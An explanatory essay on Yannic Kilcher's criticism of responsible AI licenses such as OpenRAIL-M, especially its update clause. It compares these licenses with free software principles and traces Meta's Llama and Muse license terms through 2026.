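# Yannic Kilcher's critique of use-restricted AI model licenses

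## Kilcher, model licenses and the meaning of open source

AI developers often publish their models for anyone to download under a license. Since 2022, many of these licenses have forbidden particular uses. The license of BLOOM, a multilingual language model, forbids using it to spread verifiably false information or to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Supporters call such licenses Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL. Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, rejects them. In the autumn of 2022, in *Yannic Kilcher Videos (Audio Only)*, the podcast edition of the YouTube channel, Kilcher called them "stupid, counterproductive" and wrote that they "have a dangerous legal loophole in them".

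The dispute concerns many published models. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) examined the model repositories that carried a license on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. RAIL licenses covered 1% of these repositories in September 2022, 10% in January 2023 and 24% (of 174,163) in January 2024. These figures probably overstate how many developers chose the restrictions, since anyone who publishes a modified copy of a RAIL model has to keep its terms. RAIL licenses also ranked only fourth by downloads. Still, a flaw in the standard text would recur in tens of thousands of models.

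### Kilcher's work and videos

Kilcher's channel explains new research papers and comments on AI news. His video *LLaMA*, a 41-minute walk through Meta's paper on its first Llama language models, reached more than 81,000 views on a channel with 298,000 subscribers. He also co-founded DeepJudge, a Zurich company that builds AI search software for law firms, though he trained in computer science, not law. From December 2022 he streamed coding sessions for OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open chat assistant like ChatGPT, and in April 2023 he announced its release. He therefore also knows licenses from the publisher's side, because OpenAssistant had to work around Meta's terms and he had earlier released GPT-4chan, a language model trained on an abusive message board.

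Six of Kilcher's videos relate to licenses. His notes for most of them give chapter headings and links without any argument, so they show which subjects the videos cover but not his position on each.

- Autumn 2022, before November 13: "The New AI Model Licenses have a Legal Loophole", on the licenses of BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion. The notes link to a replacement license, OpenRAIL++.
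- March 2, 2023: the LLaMA video, with a chapter of about three and a half minutes under the heading "Rant on Open-Sourcing".
- March 11, 2023: a news episode with a chapter on the leak of LLaMA's weights.
- March 18, 2023: a news episode with a chapter on a proposal to change LLaMA's license.
- May 12, 2023: a news episode with a chapter on StarCoder, a model that writes program code, and a link to its license agreement.
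- May 21, 2023: "OpenAI suggests AI licenses", on a hearing in the US Senate.

### What a model license does

Copyright gives a program's author control over who may copy, change and distribute it. A license is the author's permission to do some of these things, usually on conditions. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020), which sets out the theory behind RAIL, lists the minimum parts of a license: a licensor who holds the rights, a licensee who receives the permission, the property in question, and the restrictions. If the licensee breaches the license, the licensor can sue for breach of contract or for infringement of the underlying rights. To do so, the licensor has to discover the breach and be ready to go to court or arbitration.

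An AI model has several parts, which can carry different licenses. The source code defines the model's structure and runs it. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, 176 billion of them in BLOOM. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own hardware, where the developer can't see how it is used. BLOOM's license restricted the use of the weights and left the code under ordinary open source terms. Whether copyright covers weights at all is a separate legal question, and the longest chapter in Kilcher's license video is about copyright.

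There are two older types of software license that allow free copying. A permissive license, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, lets people do almost anything, including selling a modified version and keeping its source code private, provided they preserve the copyright notice. A copyleft license, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), requires anyone who distributes a modified version to do so under the same terms and provide its source code. OpenRAIL-M, the type of license that BLOOM and Stable Diffusion use, combines elements of both and adds a list of forbidden uses.

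| | Permissive (MIT, Apache 2.0) | Copyleft (GPL) | OpenRAIL-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use for any purpose | Yes | Yes | No, the license forbids listed uses |
| Modify and redistribute | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to disclose source code when redistributing | No | Yes | No |
| What must accompany a redistributed version | Copyright notice and license text | The same license | At least the same use restrictions |

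The RAIL Initiative's *FAQ* compares the requirement to pass on OpenRAIL-M's use restrictions with copyleft, and gives the example of a company that adapts a model for a commercial chatbot. The company may sell the chatbot on its own terms, but those terms must repeat the restrictions for its customers. OpenRAIL-M does use the same legal device as copyleft licenses such as the GPL, but it requires people to pass on prohibitions instead of freedoms.

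The video of May 21, 2023 concerns a different kind of license. At the Senate hearing that month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed that a government agency license the development of the most capable AI models. Such a license would be a permit that developers would need before they could go ahead, and that a public authority would issue and could revoke. A model license, by contrast, comes from the developer, binds the people who download the model, and rests on private rights. Contractor and colleagues say in a footnote that by "license" they mean a contract and not a permit or certificate. Objecting to RAIL therefore doesn't commit anyone to a position on permits. Someone who wants public law to deal with harmful uses of AI can oppose every use restriction in a model license and still favor government permits, or oppose both.

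### Freedom 0 and the Open Source Definition

The notes to Kilcher's license video link to two pages of the GNU Project, the home of the free software movement. One lists the four freedoms that make a program "free software", starting with freedom 0, the freedom to run the program as you wish, for any purpose. The other is a 2012 essay defending freedom 0 by Richard Stallman, who founded the movement. Kilcher may not agree with every step of the essay, but it contains the fullest case for the standard Kilcher pointed viewers to.

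In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, Stallman notes that a free license exempts nobody from the law, so a clause against fraud adds nothing in a country where fraud is a crime. Torture by governments is a harder case, because governments often excuse it. But a developer would have to enforce the license in the state's courts, and a state that gets torture victims' lawsuits dismissed will get the developer's lawsuit dismissed too. This reasoning applies to states and, as Stallman adds, to businesses with powerful lobbies, but not to the ordinary firm or individual whom a developer could take to court.

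Stallman has a different doubt about restrictions on private conduct. Free software licenses are based on copyright, and a clause restricting what people do with a program may go beyond what copyright allows, much like a condition on how readers can use the information in a book.

If courts did enforce such clauses, each developer would write a different list of restrictions, because developers disagree about ethics. The animal rights group PETA proposed a license against causing pain to animals with a spine, while Stallman supports medical experiments on animals. An operating system combines hundreds of programs, so its users would have to check hundreds of lists before starting a task. Stallman expects most of them would switch to proprietary software. His prediction applies less to AI, since an application may depend on only one model. McDuff and colleagues favor use restrictions but share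 part of his concern. They compared 77 clauses from seven responsible AI licenses and concluded that without standard wording, the licenses will confuse users and lose their effect.

Stallman's moral objection to use restrictions would apply even if they could be perfectly enforced. He argues that a company that sells pens should have no power over what its customers write, even if one writes an order to torture a dissident, and that software developers have no better claim to such power over their users.

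The second standard is the Open Source Definition, a list of conditions that a license must meet before its software counts as open source. Developers can still publish under licenses that fail it. Clause 5 bars discrimination against persons or groups, and clause 6 bars restrictions on any field of endeavor. Prodromou (2005) explained in a mailing list post, *restricting the use of open source software*, that clause 5 is about who people are and clause 6 is about what they do. A ban on military staff would break clause 5, while a ban on lethal uses by anyone would break clause 6.

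The official reasons are more practical than Stallman's. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), clause 5 exists so that the greatest diversity of people can contribute, and clause 6 mainly so that nobody can exclude commercial users. Neither reason has much to do with disinformation or surveillance. Bruce Perens, who wrote the definition, gave a broader reason in *The Open Source Definition* (1999), arguing that software must be as usable in an abortion clinic as by an anti-abortion organization, and that such disputes belong in Congress.

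Perens also described an electronic design program that the University of California, Berkeley, once licensed on the condition that the South African police not use it. He thought the sentiment laudable under apartheid. By 1999 apartheid had ended, but the ban still bound everyone who held the program under that license or received a version derived from it. OpenRAIL-M's restrictions also carry over to derived versions. The RAIL Initiative advises users who have fixed the defect that justified a restriction to ask the licensor for a separate license.

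Both standards leave harmful use to the law. Perens called it a common misunderstanding that a license needs to prohibit crimes, since every license operates alongside civil and criminal law. The Open Source Initiative allows a license to remind users of export controls that already bind them, but not to make compliance a condition of the license. It also says that a developer cannot stop "evil people" from using an open source program: "Giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too." Its later definition of open source AI extends this rule to models and weights, which people must be able to use for any purpose without asking permission.

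### The origin of the RAIL family

The supporters of RAIL doubt that the law can do this job alone. McDuff and colleagues date the first proposal for such licenses to 2018. The RAIL Initiative, whose members include computer scientists and a lawyer, followed in 2019 and began with licenses for source code and finished software. Contractor and colleagues argue that ethical guidelines for AI are not binding, and that legislation comes late and often from people with no direct experience of computing. As an example of delay, they cite the US Federal Trade Commission, which sued Facebook in December 2020 over purchases the company made in 2012 and 2014.

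They also point to a difference between AI models and most earlier software. Stallman thinks developers can legitimately influence how their software is used only by choosing which features to build. Developers of general models have much less of that choice. The same kind of image model, trained on different data, can recognize faces or find cancer in a mammogram, and a text generator that drafts letters can also draft fake news. A worried developer could hold the model back, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it first released only a small version of its text generator GPT-2. Contractor and colleagues offer licensing as a less extreme option that lets developers publish widely and still set limits according to "*their* view" of proper use. Stallman objects to that power. A pen is also a general tool, so generality alone does not answer his objection, though it makes both misuse and developers'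 control over use more consequential.

A stronger reply is that a license can address the defects of a particular model. McDuff and colleagues imagine a translation system with a high error rate, which would be harmless for recreation but dangerous for medical documents. A legislature can hardly write a rule for each such system, whereas its developer knows where it fails. A warning in the documentation would also tell users about those failures, without forbidding anything. McDuff and colleagues answer that documentation cannot be enforced, but this means that the value of a restriction depends on whether anyone enforces it.

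Muñoz Ferrandis (2023), in *Responsible AI Licenses*, gives a social reason instead. An ordinary open source license can come across as "Do whatever you want with it", as if the developer didn't care about the results. Muñoz Ferrandis, who worked at Hugging Face and for the RAIL Initiative, hopes that restrictions passed from user to user will become norms that people respect without a lawsuit, as programmers already respect the GPL.

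The names date from August 2022, just after BigScience, the research collaboration that built BLOOM, had released it under the first license of the family written for a model. The license's drafters noticed that Meta had also attached use restrictions to several models, but that its license for one of them, the language model OPT, allowed only research. The same name was about to cover two very different kinds of license. The RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* defines a RAIL as a license that forbids certain uses and requires all later licenses for the material, or for anything derived from it, to forbid at least the same ones. The prefix "Open" means that the material is free of charge and that recipients may modify it and license it to others. A final letter marks what the restrictions cover: D for data, A for applications, M for models, S for source code. An OpenRAIL-M license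 therefore lets anyone use, change and redistribute a model, except for the forbidden uses.

The RAIL Initiative states in capital letters that "open" in this scheme does not mean open source, citing clause 6. Kilcher's opponents therefore don't dispute his point about the definition, but some would rather change it. Tarkowski, in *On the emerging landscape of open AI*, written for the Open Source Initiative's website, argued that whether RAIL licenses are truly open matters less than whether the open source movement should accept responsible licensing as a variety of openness. The Free Software Foundation has refused to accept it. In an April 2026 letter, which the blogger wxie (2026) republished in *RAIL*, the Foundation calls the licenses nonfree and unethical, and urges people who want software to reduce social injustice to oppose them.

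## The OpenRAIL-M license of Stable Diffusion and BLOOM

Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022. CompVis, one of the research groups that developed it, published the weights under the *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* license (2022), which has twelve numbered paragraphs and an attachment listing forbidden uses. BigScience had written a license for BLOOM alone slightly earlier, then adapted it for other developers to use with their own models. BigScience (2022) dated this general version August 18. The Stable Diffusion license is dated four days later and repeats most of the general version word for word.

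### The grant and its conditions

Paragraph 2 gives every user a worldwide, free, perpetual and irrevocable copyright license to reproduce, display, sublicense and distribute the model and anything derived from it. Paragraph 3 adds a patent license, which ends if the user sues anyone on the ground that the model infringes a patent. The copyright license has no similar clause ending it when a user breaks the rules. Since it is granted "subject to the terms and conditions" of the license, a licensor could argue that a user who ignores them has no permission, but the text doesn't state this explicitly.

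Paragraph 4 requires anyone who distributes the model to include a copy of the license, mark the files they changed, keep the copyright notices and write the use restrictions into their own terms "as an enforceable provision". Otherwise they may choose their own terms for a modified version. Two definitions widen this duty. Distribution includes offering the model as a web service, which the ordinary GPL doesn't count as distribution. A derivative includes any model trained on Stable Diffusion's output to perform similarly. On paper, the restrictions therefore extend to a developer who trains such a model on collected images without ever downloading the weights.

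One developer published a model derived from Stable Diffusion under the permissive Apache 2.0 license. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Update license*, a commenter complimented the model, explained that it did not comply with the original license, and asked the developer to add the restrictions. The commenter made no threat, but appealed to a culture of sharing that "depends on all of us". Muñoz Ferrandis hopes that use restrictions will spread this way, as a norm among programmers.

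Paragraph 5 binds users to the list of forbidden uses, limits them to lawful purposes, and obliges them to "require" their own users to comply. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023), the lawyer Kyle Mitchell tested paragraphs 4 and 5 on an invented case in which BigScience releases a model, a company improves it, and a stranger uses the improved version to harass someone online. The company had to make the restrictions enforceable, but Mitchell could not tell whether it also had to enforce them, or whether BigScience or the victim could sue. "Require" might mean anything from calling out the harasser to going to court.

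In paragraph 6, the licensor gives up any claim to the images people generate but holds those people accountable for the images and their "subsequent uses". Read literally, that includes what strangers do with an image after its maker posts it.

The eleven forbidden uses stand in Attachment A. They apply several different tests:

- Some turn on other law. Users may not violate any applicable law or regulation, from local to international.
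- Others turn on harmful aims or conduct. Users may not exploit or harm minors, spread verifiably false information in order to harm others, defame or harass people, or exploit a group's vulnerabilities to distort its members' behavior in a harmful way.
- A third kind depends on effects. Users may not generate personal information that can be used to harm someone, fully automate decisions that damage a person's legal rights, or discriminate on the basis of protected characteristics, social behavior or personality, even unintentionally.
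- Two bans cover whole fields of activity. Users may not provide medical advice and "medical results interpretation", or generate information for the administration of justice, law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes.

BigScience's general version also bans users from publishing machine-generated content without saying that a machine made it, and from impersonating people without their consent, for instance with deepfakes. The RAIL Initiative confirms that the Stable Diffusion license dropped both bans. Dropping the impersonation ban is odd for an image generator, the kind of model best suited to making deepfakes, though the clauses on harassment and harmful falsehoods would still cover many of them.

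### Whether OpenRAIL counts as open source

Kilcher's 28-minute video introduces these licenses, then discusses open source software and the problem of bad uses. The GNU texts linked in the notes suggest he argues that a license prohibiting bad uses denies users freedom 0.

The RAIL Initiative accepts that its licenses are not open source, and says that its main aim is not "to evangelize what is open and what is not". It also says that the existing open source licenses were written for source and binary code, not for models or datasets. That is a good reason to write a new license for weights, but it doesn't explain the use restrictions. A developer could keep the grants in paragraphs 2 and 3, delete paragraph 5 and Attachment A, and have a permissive license made for models.

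The Initiative also acknowledges that if developers move a model from a permissive license to OpenRAIL, nobody can release a derivative of the new version under an open source license. It warns that some users may stay with the old version or leave.

A lawyer writing on the website of the software company Sonar, in the weeks around the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5, reached the same conclusion about the definition. The lawyer predicted that any company that requires absolute freedom in running its infrastructure would try to reject the license, but also found that people were working together on these models. Programmers had made Stable Diffusion faster and reduced the memory it needs, and companies had begun to build core products on it. The model was open in this everyday sense. The lawyer compared it with Linux, which executives once rejected because of the GPL while their employees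 used it anyway.

The Free Software Foundation took up the question more than three years after Kilcher's video. Its April 2026 statement, which Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes at length, adds an objection unrelated to harmful uses. The Foundation argues that people need the training data, the training settings and the source code as well as the trained model to control their own computing, and that RAIL licenses require none of these. A company could keep all of them secret and still market its model as responsible.

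The text of OpenRAIL-M supports this objection, since it excludes the training data from the license and covers source code only "if any" accompanies the model. However, weights released under the MIT license can have the same gap, so the objection applies to most open-weight models and is not a reason to prefer a permissive license to OpenRAIL.

Several Slashdot readers accused the Foundation of inconsistency, because the GPL is also a list of restrictions. But the GPL's conditions apply to people who pass a program on, and never restrict what someone uses it for. The Foundation's remaining complaint is that use restrictions keep people from using a program "for the common good". Whether they do depends on how well the list of forbidden uses separates good applications from bad ones, which Kilcher discusses next in his video.

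### Good and bad applications

Kilcher's notes have only a heading here, but an example shows how the wording of Attachment A applies. A clinic might have patients who speak a language that few of its doctors can write. A developer could adapt a multilingual model released under BigScience's license to explain blood test results in that language, with a doctor who can read it checking each explanation before the patient sees it. The license forbids this as "medical results interpretation", with no exception for accurate systems, medical supervision or patients who consent.

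The license also forbids generating information for use in an asylum process, which covers a charity that uses the model to translate a refugee's testimony for an asylum application. The drafters were clearly thinking of something else, since their example is predicting from a person's writing that the person will commit a crime.

The list also allows some harmful uses. Under the Stable Diffusion license, a political campaign could post thousands of machine-written opinions on a forum under invented names. Opinions are not "verifiably false", and one of the two rules CompVis dropped would have required the campaign to label them as machine-written.

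Better drafting would solve some of these problems but, according to Sonar's analysis, probably not all of them. Criminal law and product liability law typically fill hundreds of pages, not counting the court decisions that interpret them, so a one-page version will forbid too much in some places and too little in others.

McDuff and colleagues' point that developers know where their own model fails is a reasonable defense of the medical ban. But paragraph 4 applies the ban to every derivative, including one that somebody has made reliable. The RAIL Initiative's remedy, a separate license from the original licensor, may be hard to obtain. Stable Diffusion's copyright notice names Robin Rombach, Patrick Esser "and contributors", and the license defines "Licensor" to include anyone who may have rights in the model, so a small clinic would not know whose permission was enough.

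The Initiative also replies that no list can cover every harmful use, and that licensors should choose restrictions to suit their own model. Tailored lists would fit each model better, but users would have to check many different lists, which is the problem Stallman raised. Sonar asks whether each version of the attachment is in effect a separate license, and whether developers could combine models whose lists differ.

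It also contains an argument that would justify Kilcher's word "counterproductive". Hospitals and medical device makers have large compliance departments, so they will probably obey the medical ban, while serial harassers don't read license agreements. On this view, the license prevents supervised medical uses and does not reduce harassment. The argument is weaker for other items on the list. Employers, insurers and banks also have compliance departments, and they are the most likely to use algorithms to discriminate or to automate decisions about people's rights, so a rule that only law-abiding companies follow could still do some good there.

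### The update clause

In his notes, Kilcher promises a "dangerous legal loophole" but doesn't identify the clause that contains it. The best evidence is the replacement license he offers alongside the video, which, according to the RAIL Initiative, mainly deletes part of paragraph 7. The loophole is very probably the update clause in that paragraph, although neither Kilcher's notes nor the Initiative's account makes the connection explicitly.

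In paragraph 7, the licensor reserves the right to restrict (remotely or otherwise) use that violates the license, to update the model electronically, and to modify its output through updates. The paragraph also requires users to "undertake reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model". Only the right to restrict use depends on a violation, so the other terms also apply to users who have complied with the license.

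Suppose a small studio illustrates children's books with Stable Diffusion. It runs the model on its own computers, has adapted the weights to its house style, and complies with every item in Attachment A. The licensor then releases a new version that produces worse images or blocks subjects the studio needs. Paragraph 7 still requires the studio to make reasonable efforts to switch. If it makes none, it breaches that paragraph, and its use of the old version is then arguably a use "in violation of this License", which the licensor may restrict.

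On this literal reading, a licensor can turn a compliant user into a violator just by publishing a new version. Paragraph 7 also doesn't require the new version to have the same license, so it could come with a longer list of forbidden uses. A permission that is perpetual and irrevocable under paragraph 2 would then depend on decisions the licensor makes years later.

Sonar's analysis calls this "in some ways the most radical clause in the license". It argues that many companies would object more to an outsider's control over their running systems than to the ethical rules. It also points out that paragraph 7 gives no way to resolve the conflict if a user adds a function to the model and the next official version deliberately blocks it.

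The RAIL Initiative explains that BigScience intended paragraph 7 for rare emergencies. If a model turned out to have a critical fault that could cause harm, users would have to make reasonable efforts to switch to a repaired version. This purpose is sensible, but the paragraph mentions neither faults nor harm. The Initiative acknowledges that people could read it as a duty to pay for every update, even one of lower quality.

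The danger is reduced because the license requires only "reasonable efforts" to update, a phrase it doesn't define. The studio could argue that retraining its adapted model to get worse pictures is unreasonable. It could also dispute what counts as the latest version, because the license defines "the Model" as the weights that accompany the license, and a newly trained model may be a different one.

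Such a case arose in November 2022, when Stability AI, the company that led the release of Stable Diffusion, released Stable Diffusion 2. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted*, the most relevant change was a new text encoder, the component that translates a written description into numbers that guide the image. A user of version 1 who disliked version 2 could plausibly have argued that it was a different model, but a court might not have agreed.

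The biggest limit on paragraph 7 is technical, because it reserves a right to restrict and update the model remotely but doesn't create any means of doing so. Weights on the studio's own disk have no connection to the licensor unless the studio runs them with software that fetches updates. If the studio used a web service instead, the provider could replace the model at any time, regardless of paragraph 7.

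The remaining risk is legal, and it falls mainly on careful businesses whose lawyers, investors or customers check the terms of everything they use. "Dangerous" is a fair description for them but an exaggeration for a hobbyist with a local copy. Publishers of derivatives may also leave the duty to update out of their own terms, because paragraph 4 requires them to repeat only the use restrictions there, though they must still provide a copy of the original license.

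### OpenRAIL++ and Stability AI's Open RAIL++-M

Kilcher's replacement license removes the duty to use the latest version of the model. The RAIL Initiative lists it as "OpenRAIL++-M" and credits Kilcher. The license is a template that leaves the preamble and use restrictions blank for publishers to fill in as they see fit.

Kilcher calls responsible AI licenses stupid, but writing his own template makes sense as a way to limit their harm, since developers who insist on use restrictions can at least have them without the update clause. The template also shows that his objections are independent of one another. Removing the update clause closes the loophole, but if a publisher fills in the old Attachment A, the license is still not open source and still forbids the clinic's blood test explanations.

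Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion 2 under a license with almost the same name, CreativeML Open RAIL++-M, dated November 24, 2022. ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalog of software licenses, reproduces the text in *BigScience Open RAIL-M2 License* (2022) and classifies it as "Proprietary Free". Stability AI kept the preamble and all eleven forbidden uses but reduced paragraph 7 to the right to restrict use that violates the license.

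| | BigScience OpenRAIL-M | CreativeML OpenRAIL-M | Stability AI's Open RAIL++-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in 2022 | August 18 | August 22 | November 24 |
| Forbidden uses | 13 | 11 | 11 |
| Must label machine-generated content | Yes | No | No |
| Specific ban on impersonation | Yes | No | No |
| Licensor may restrict use that violates the license | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Licensor may update the model and modify its output | Yes | Yes | No |
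| User must make reasonable efforts to use the latest version | Yes | Yes | No |

Under the new text, the studio would be allowed to keep an old version. The change did not help people who stayed with Stable Diffusion 1 under the August license. If they had followed that license's duty to update and treated version 2 as the latest version, they would have moved to a license without that duty.

Stability AI may have taken up Kilcher's proposal or responded to others who made the same complaint about paragraph 7. The name and the timing, within weeks of Kilcher's video, suggest a link to Kilcher, but Stability AI's text doesn't mention Kilcher, and the RAIL Initiative attributes the complaint to "some in the AI community".

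The drafters of the next license in the family also turned against the update clause. BigCode, the research project that later built StarCoder, was preparing a license for models that write code, and the RAIL Initiative expected it to drop the clause "as with OpenRAIL++-M". The first version, BigCode's *CodeML Open RAIL-M v0.1 License* (2022), followed on December 22. Kilcher's critics had largely come to oppose the update clause too, but they still supported use restrictions, and the Initiative expected BigCode to add new ones specific to code.

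## Meta's Llama licenses

Unlike OpenRAIL-M, Meta's first license for LLaMA controlled who could get the weights. When Meta announced the models on February 24, 2023, researchers in universities, government, civil society and industrial laboratories could apply for access, and Meta decided case by case. Those it approved could use the weights only for noncommercial research. Meta said it set these terms to prevent misuse.

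### LLaMA and the leak of its weights

Kilcher published the LLaMA video six days later. He doesn't identify the target of its "Rant on Open-Sourcing" in his notes. It may have been Meta, which put the word "open" in its paper's title but required people to apply for the models. It may also have been OpenAI and Google, which hadn't released the weights of GPT-3 and PaLM, two models the paper compares with LLaMA.

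On March 3 a torrent of LLaMA's weights began to circulate, letting people download them from one another without applying. A GitHub user then proposed adding the link to Meta's own download instructions, supposedly to save Meta bandwidth. Kilcher linked to the proposal in the notes to the March 11 news episode and summed up the story as "LLaMA weights leak and hilarity ensues", which is an expression of amusement rather than an argument about licenses.

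The leak gave people the file but not permission to use it. Anyone who didn't care about permission could run LLaMA at once, while companies and public projects still had to follow Meta's terms. Copies soon appeared on Hugging Face. The description of one of them, *llama 7b*, tells visitors to use it only if Meta has approved their application and they have lost their copy or had trouble converting it, but only visitors' honesty enforces these conditions.

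A week after the episode on the leak, Kilcher spent ninety seconds on a public request, filed on Meta's GitHub page, to change LLaMA's license. Meta kept the noncommercial terms for LLaMA's weights and dropped those terms only with the next generation of models.

### OpenAssistant's workaround

OpenAssistant, the volunteer project that Kilcher helped lead, trained a chat model based on the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, using data that included conversations in twenty languages. According to OpenAssistant's instructions, Meta's license made it impossible to distribute LLaMA-based models directly, so the project released "XOR weights" instead.

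XOR compares two strings of bits and writes 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. If the original file contains 0110 and the retrained one 0101, the published file contains 0011. Applying XOR to the original and published files recovers the retrained file, 0101. The published file is useless without the original, so only people who already had Meta's weights could run OpenAssistant's model. A lawyer might still have asked whether a file computed from LLaMA was itself a derivative of LLaMA.

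The method was also fragile because the original weights had to match bit for bit. Users had to install exact versions of dozens of software packages, convert Meta's files, and compare checksums at each stage. OpenAssistant had tested the process only on Linux. It edited the instructions at least eight times between April 22 and 27, according to the commit history of its *oasst-sft-6-llama-30b-xor* (2023). For people who could not obtain the original weights, OpenAssistant mentioned a substitute that some users had reported to work, but offered no support for it.

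The problem did not affect the project's other work. OpenAssistant also trained chat models on Pythia, a family of models that the nonprofit EleutherAI had released under Apache 2.0, and published them in full. It released its conversation data under Apache 2.0 too. Other developers reproduced LLaMA in a project called OpenLLaMA, which followed Meta's recipe with public training data and released the weights under Apache 2.0. Kilcher covered OpenLLaMA in news episodes in May and June 2023.

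This episode is the clearest case of a model license hindering Kilcher's own work, but it isn't evidence against RAIL. A ban on redistribution hindered OpenAssistant. OpenRAIL-M contains no such ban, so the volunteers could have published their model under it in the ordinary way.

### Llama 2

The Llama 2 license (Meta, 2023), dated July 18, allows commercial use and redistribution free of charge. An employee with authority to accept it binds the employer by doing so. Four of its terms go beyond those of an ordinary permissive license.

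Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release must ask Meta for a separate license, which Meta can refuse. Only that month counts, so a start-up that grows past the threshold later keeps its rights. The consultancy ML6 (2023) told readers that this "probably isn't an issue for you", which was true of nearly everyone except companies like Google and the owners of TikTok and WeChat. The notes to Kilcher's August 2023 news video list a ranking of the world's largest social networks right after Meta's pages on Llama 2. Kilcher probably used it to work out whom the clause was meant to exclude, but the notes contain no comment on the terms.

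Another clause forbids using Llama 2 or its output to improve any other large language model. OpenAssistant would have breached the license if it had trained a Pythia model on sample conversations drafted by Llama 2, even if every conversation was harmless and the resulting model was free for everyone. OpenAI's terms of use, which Kilcher had linked in March beside an item on machine-generated training data, contained a similar rule against building competing models.

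The license also ends if the user sues Meta claiming that Llama 2 or its output infringes the user's intellectual property. This term resembles the patent clause in OpenRAIL-M but covers copyright too.

Finally, users must follow Meta's acceptable use policy. It forbids illegal activity, deception, harassment, military uses, the unauthorized practice of medicine or law, and risky activities such as operating critical infrastructure. Its medical rule is narrower than OpenRAIL-M's, so the clinic that wanted a doctor to check its blood test explanations could argue that nobody there was practicing medicine without authorization.

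### From Llama 3 to Llama 4

The Llama 3 license, released in April 2024, kept these terms and required products built on the model to display "Built with Meta Llama 3". Developers who distributed a retrained version had to begin its name with "Llama 3". With Llama 3.1, in July 2024, Meta began allowing developers to use the model's output to train other models, provided that they put "Llama" at the start of the name of any such model they distributed.

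The AI newsletter Interconnects at first treated the naming rule as minor, since most companies that build on open models never publish their own. A reader pointed out that the label also had to appear on a website, user interface or documentation page, and the newsletter's author conceded that this was "a strong rebuke". The rule can still affect a company that offers customers a model trained on Llama's output, even if the company publishes nothing.

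Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement*, dated September 25, 2024, introduced the exclusion of Europeans. Its use policy denies people who live in the European Union, and companies based there, a license for the models that process images. They may use other companies' products that contain such a model, but may not build with it themselves. Meta had earlier blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. Llama 4, released in April 2025, kept the exclusion, and because all its models process images, European developers could not license any of them.

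Meta's licenses also have a clause similar to OpenRAIL-M's update clause. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) gives a web address for its most recent copy, and the license incorporates the policy by referring to that page. If that incorporates later revisions too, Meta can forbid a use after a company has built its product around it. But a court might hold the company only to the version it accepted, and the clause doesn't require anyone to switch to a new model.

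Llama users are better off than Stable Diffusion users in one respect, because they know whose permission they need. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* has an entry for researchers, universities and government agencies that are unsure whether the terms allow their project. Meta can also make exceptions, and in November 2024 it opened Llama to US defense agencies and their contractors despite the policy's ban on military uses.

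### Meta's terms in late 2026

In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, the first of its next line of models, as a proprietary model that could not be downloaded. It offered selected partners a private preview, and Fortune (2026) reported that Meta hoped to open later versions. Two open-weight releases followed, on very different terms.

The first was Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a single powerful home computer. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* lists its license as Apache 2.0, without any of Llama's extra terms. Meta recommends, but doesn't require, that developers add their own safeguards. In the same document, Meta rates the model's chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower, and infers the same for cyberattacks and loss of control because Glimmer is weaker than Muse Spark.

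Muse Spark Open, released on October 15, is 27 times larger and has a new Muse Model License. Riley (2026) reported in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* that developers pay nothing to adapt the model or include it in their own software. A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue passes $20 million in twelve months. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta keeps its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary.

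| Release | Who needs a separate agreement | Required label | Forbidden uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, July 2023 | Companies above 700 million monthly users | None | Use policy |
| Llama 3, April 2024 | Companies above 700 million monthly users | "Built with Meta Llama 3" | Use policy |
| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | Companies above 700 million monthly users | "Built with Llama" | Use policy |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | Companies above 700 million monthly users; no license for EU developers | "Built with Llama" | Use policy |
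| Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | Nobody | None | None |
| Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Hosting companies above $20 million in revenue | "Built with Muse Spark Open" | Include military and critical infrastructure uses |

### Meta's use of "open source"

Meta announced Llama 2 as open source. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative welcomed the wider access but accused Meta of confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". It cited clauses 5 and 6 of its definition of open source. The user threshold fails clause 5 and the use policy fails clause 6. The later exclusion of Europeans breaches clause 5 even more plainly, because it depends on where a developer lives.

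It is unclear how much a developer must publish besides the weights for a language model to count as open source, but that uncertainty gives no reason to call a license open source when it turns some people away. Meta's defenders could say that a definition written for software doesn't settle the matter for models, and Brooks, in *Open Source LLMs*, a University of Michigan lecture on Llama 2, finds it "not totally clear" what "open source" means for a language model. A participant in *Case-in-Point*, a discussion on the Initiative's forum, listed what Meta would still have to publish after changing the license, including its training code and a detailed account of its data.

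Even Muse Glimmer may not meet that standard. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) calls it open source, and its license qualifies, but Meta describes the training data in only one sentence, as a mixture of public material, third-party data and information from Meta's own products. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) calls Muse Spark Open "open-weight" and acknowledges "limited commercial terms", so the Initiative would have little reason to object to the wording.

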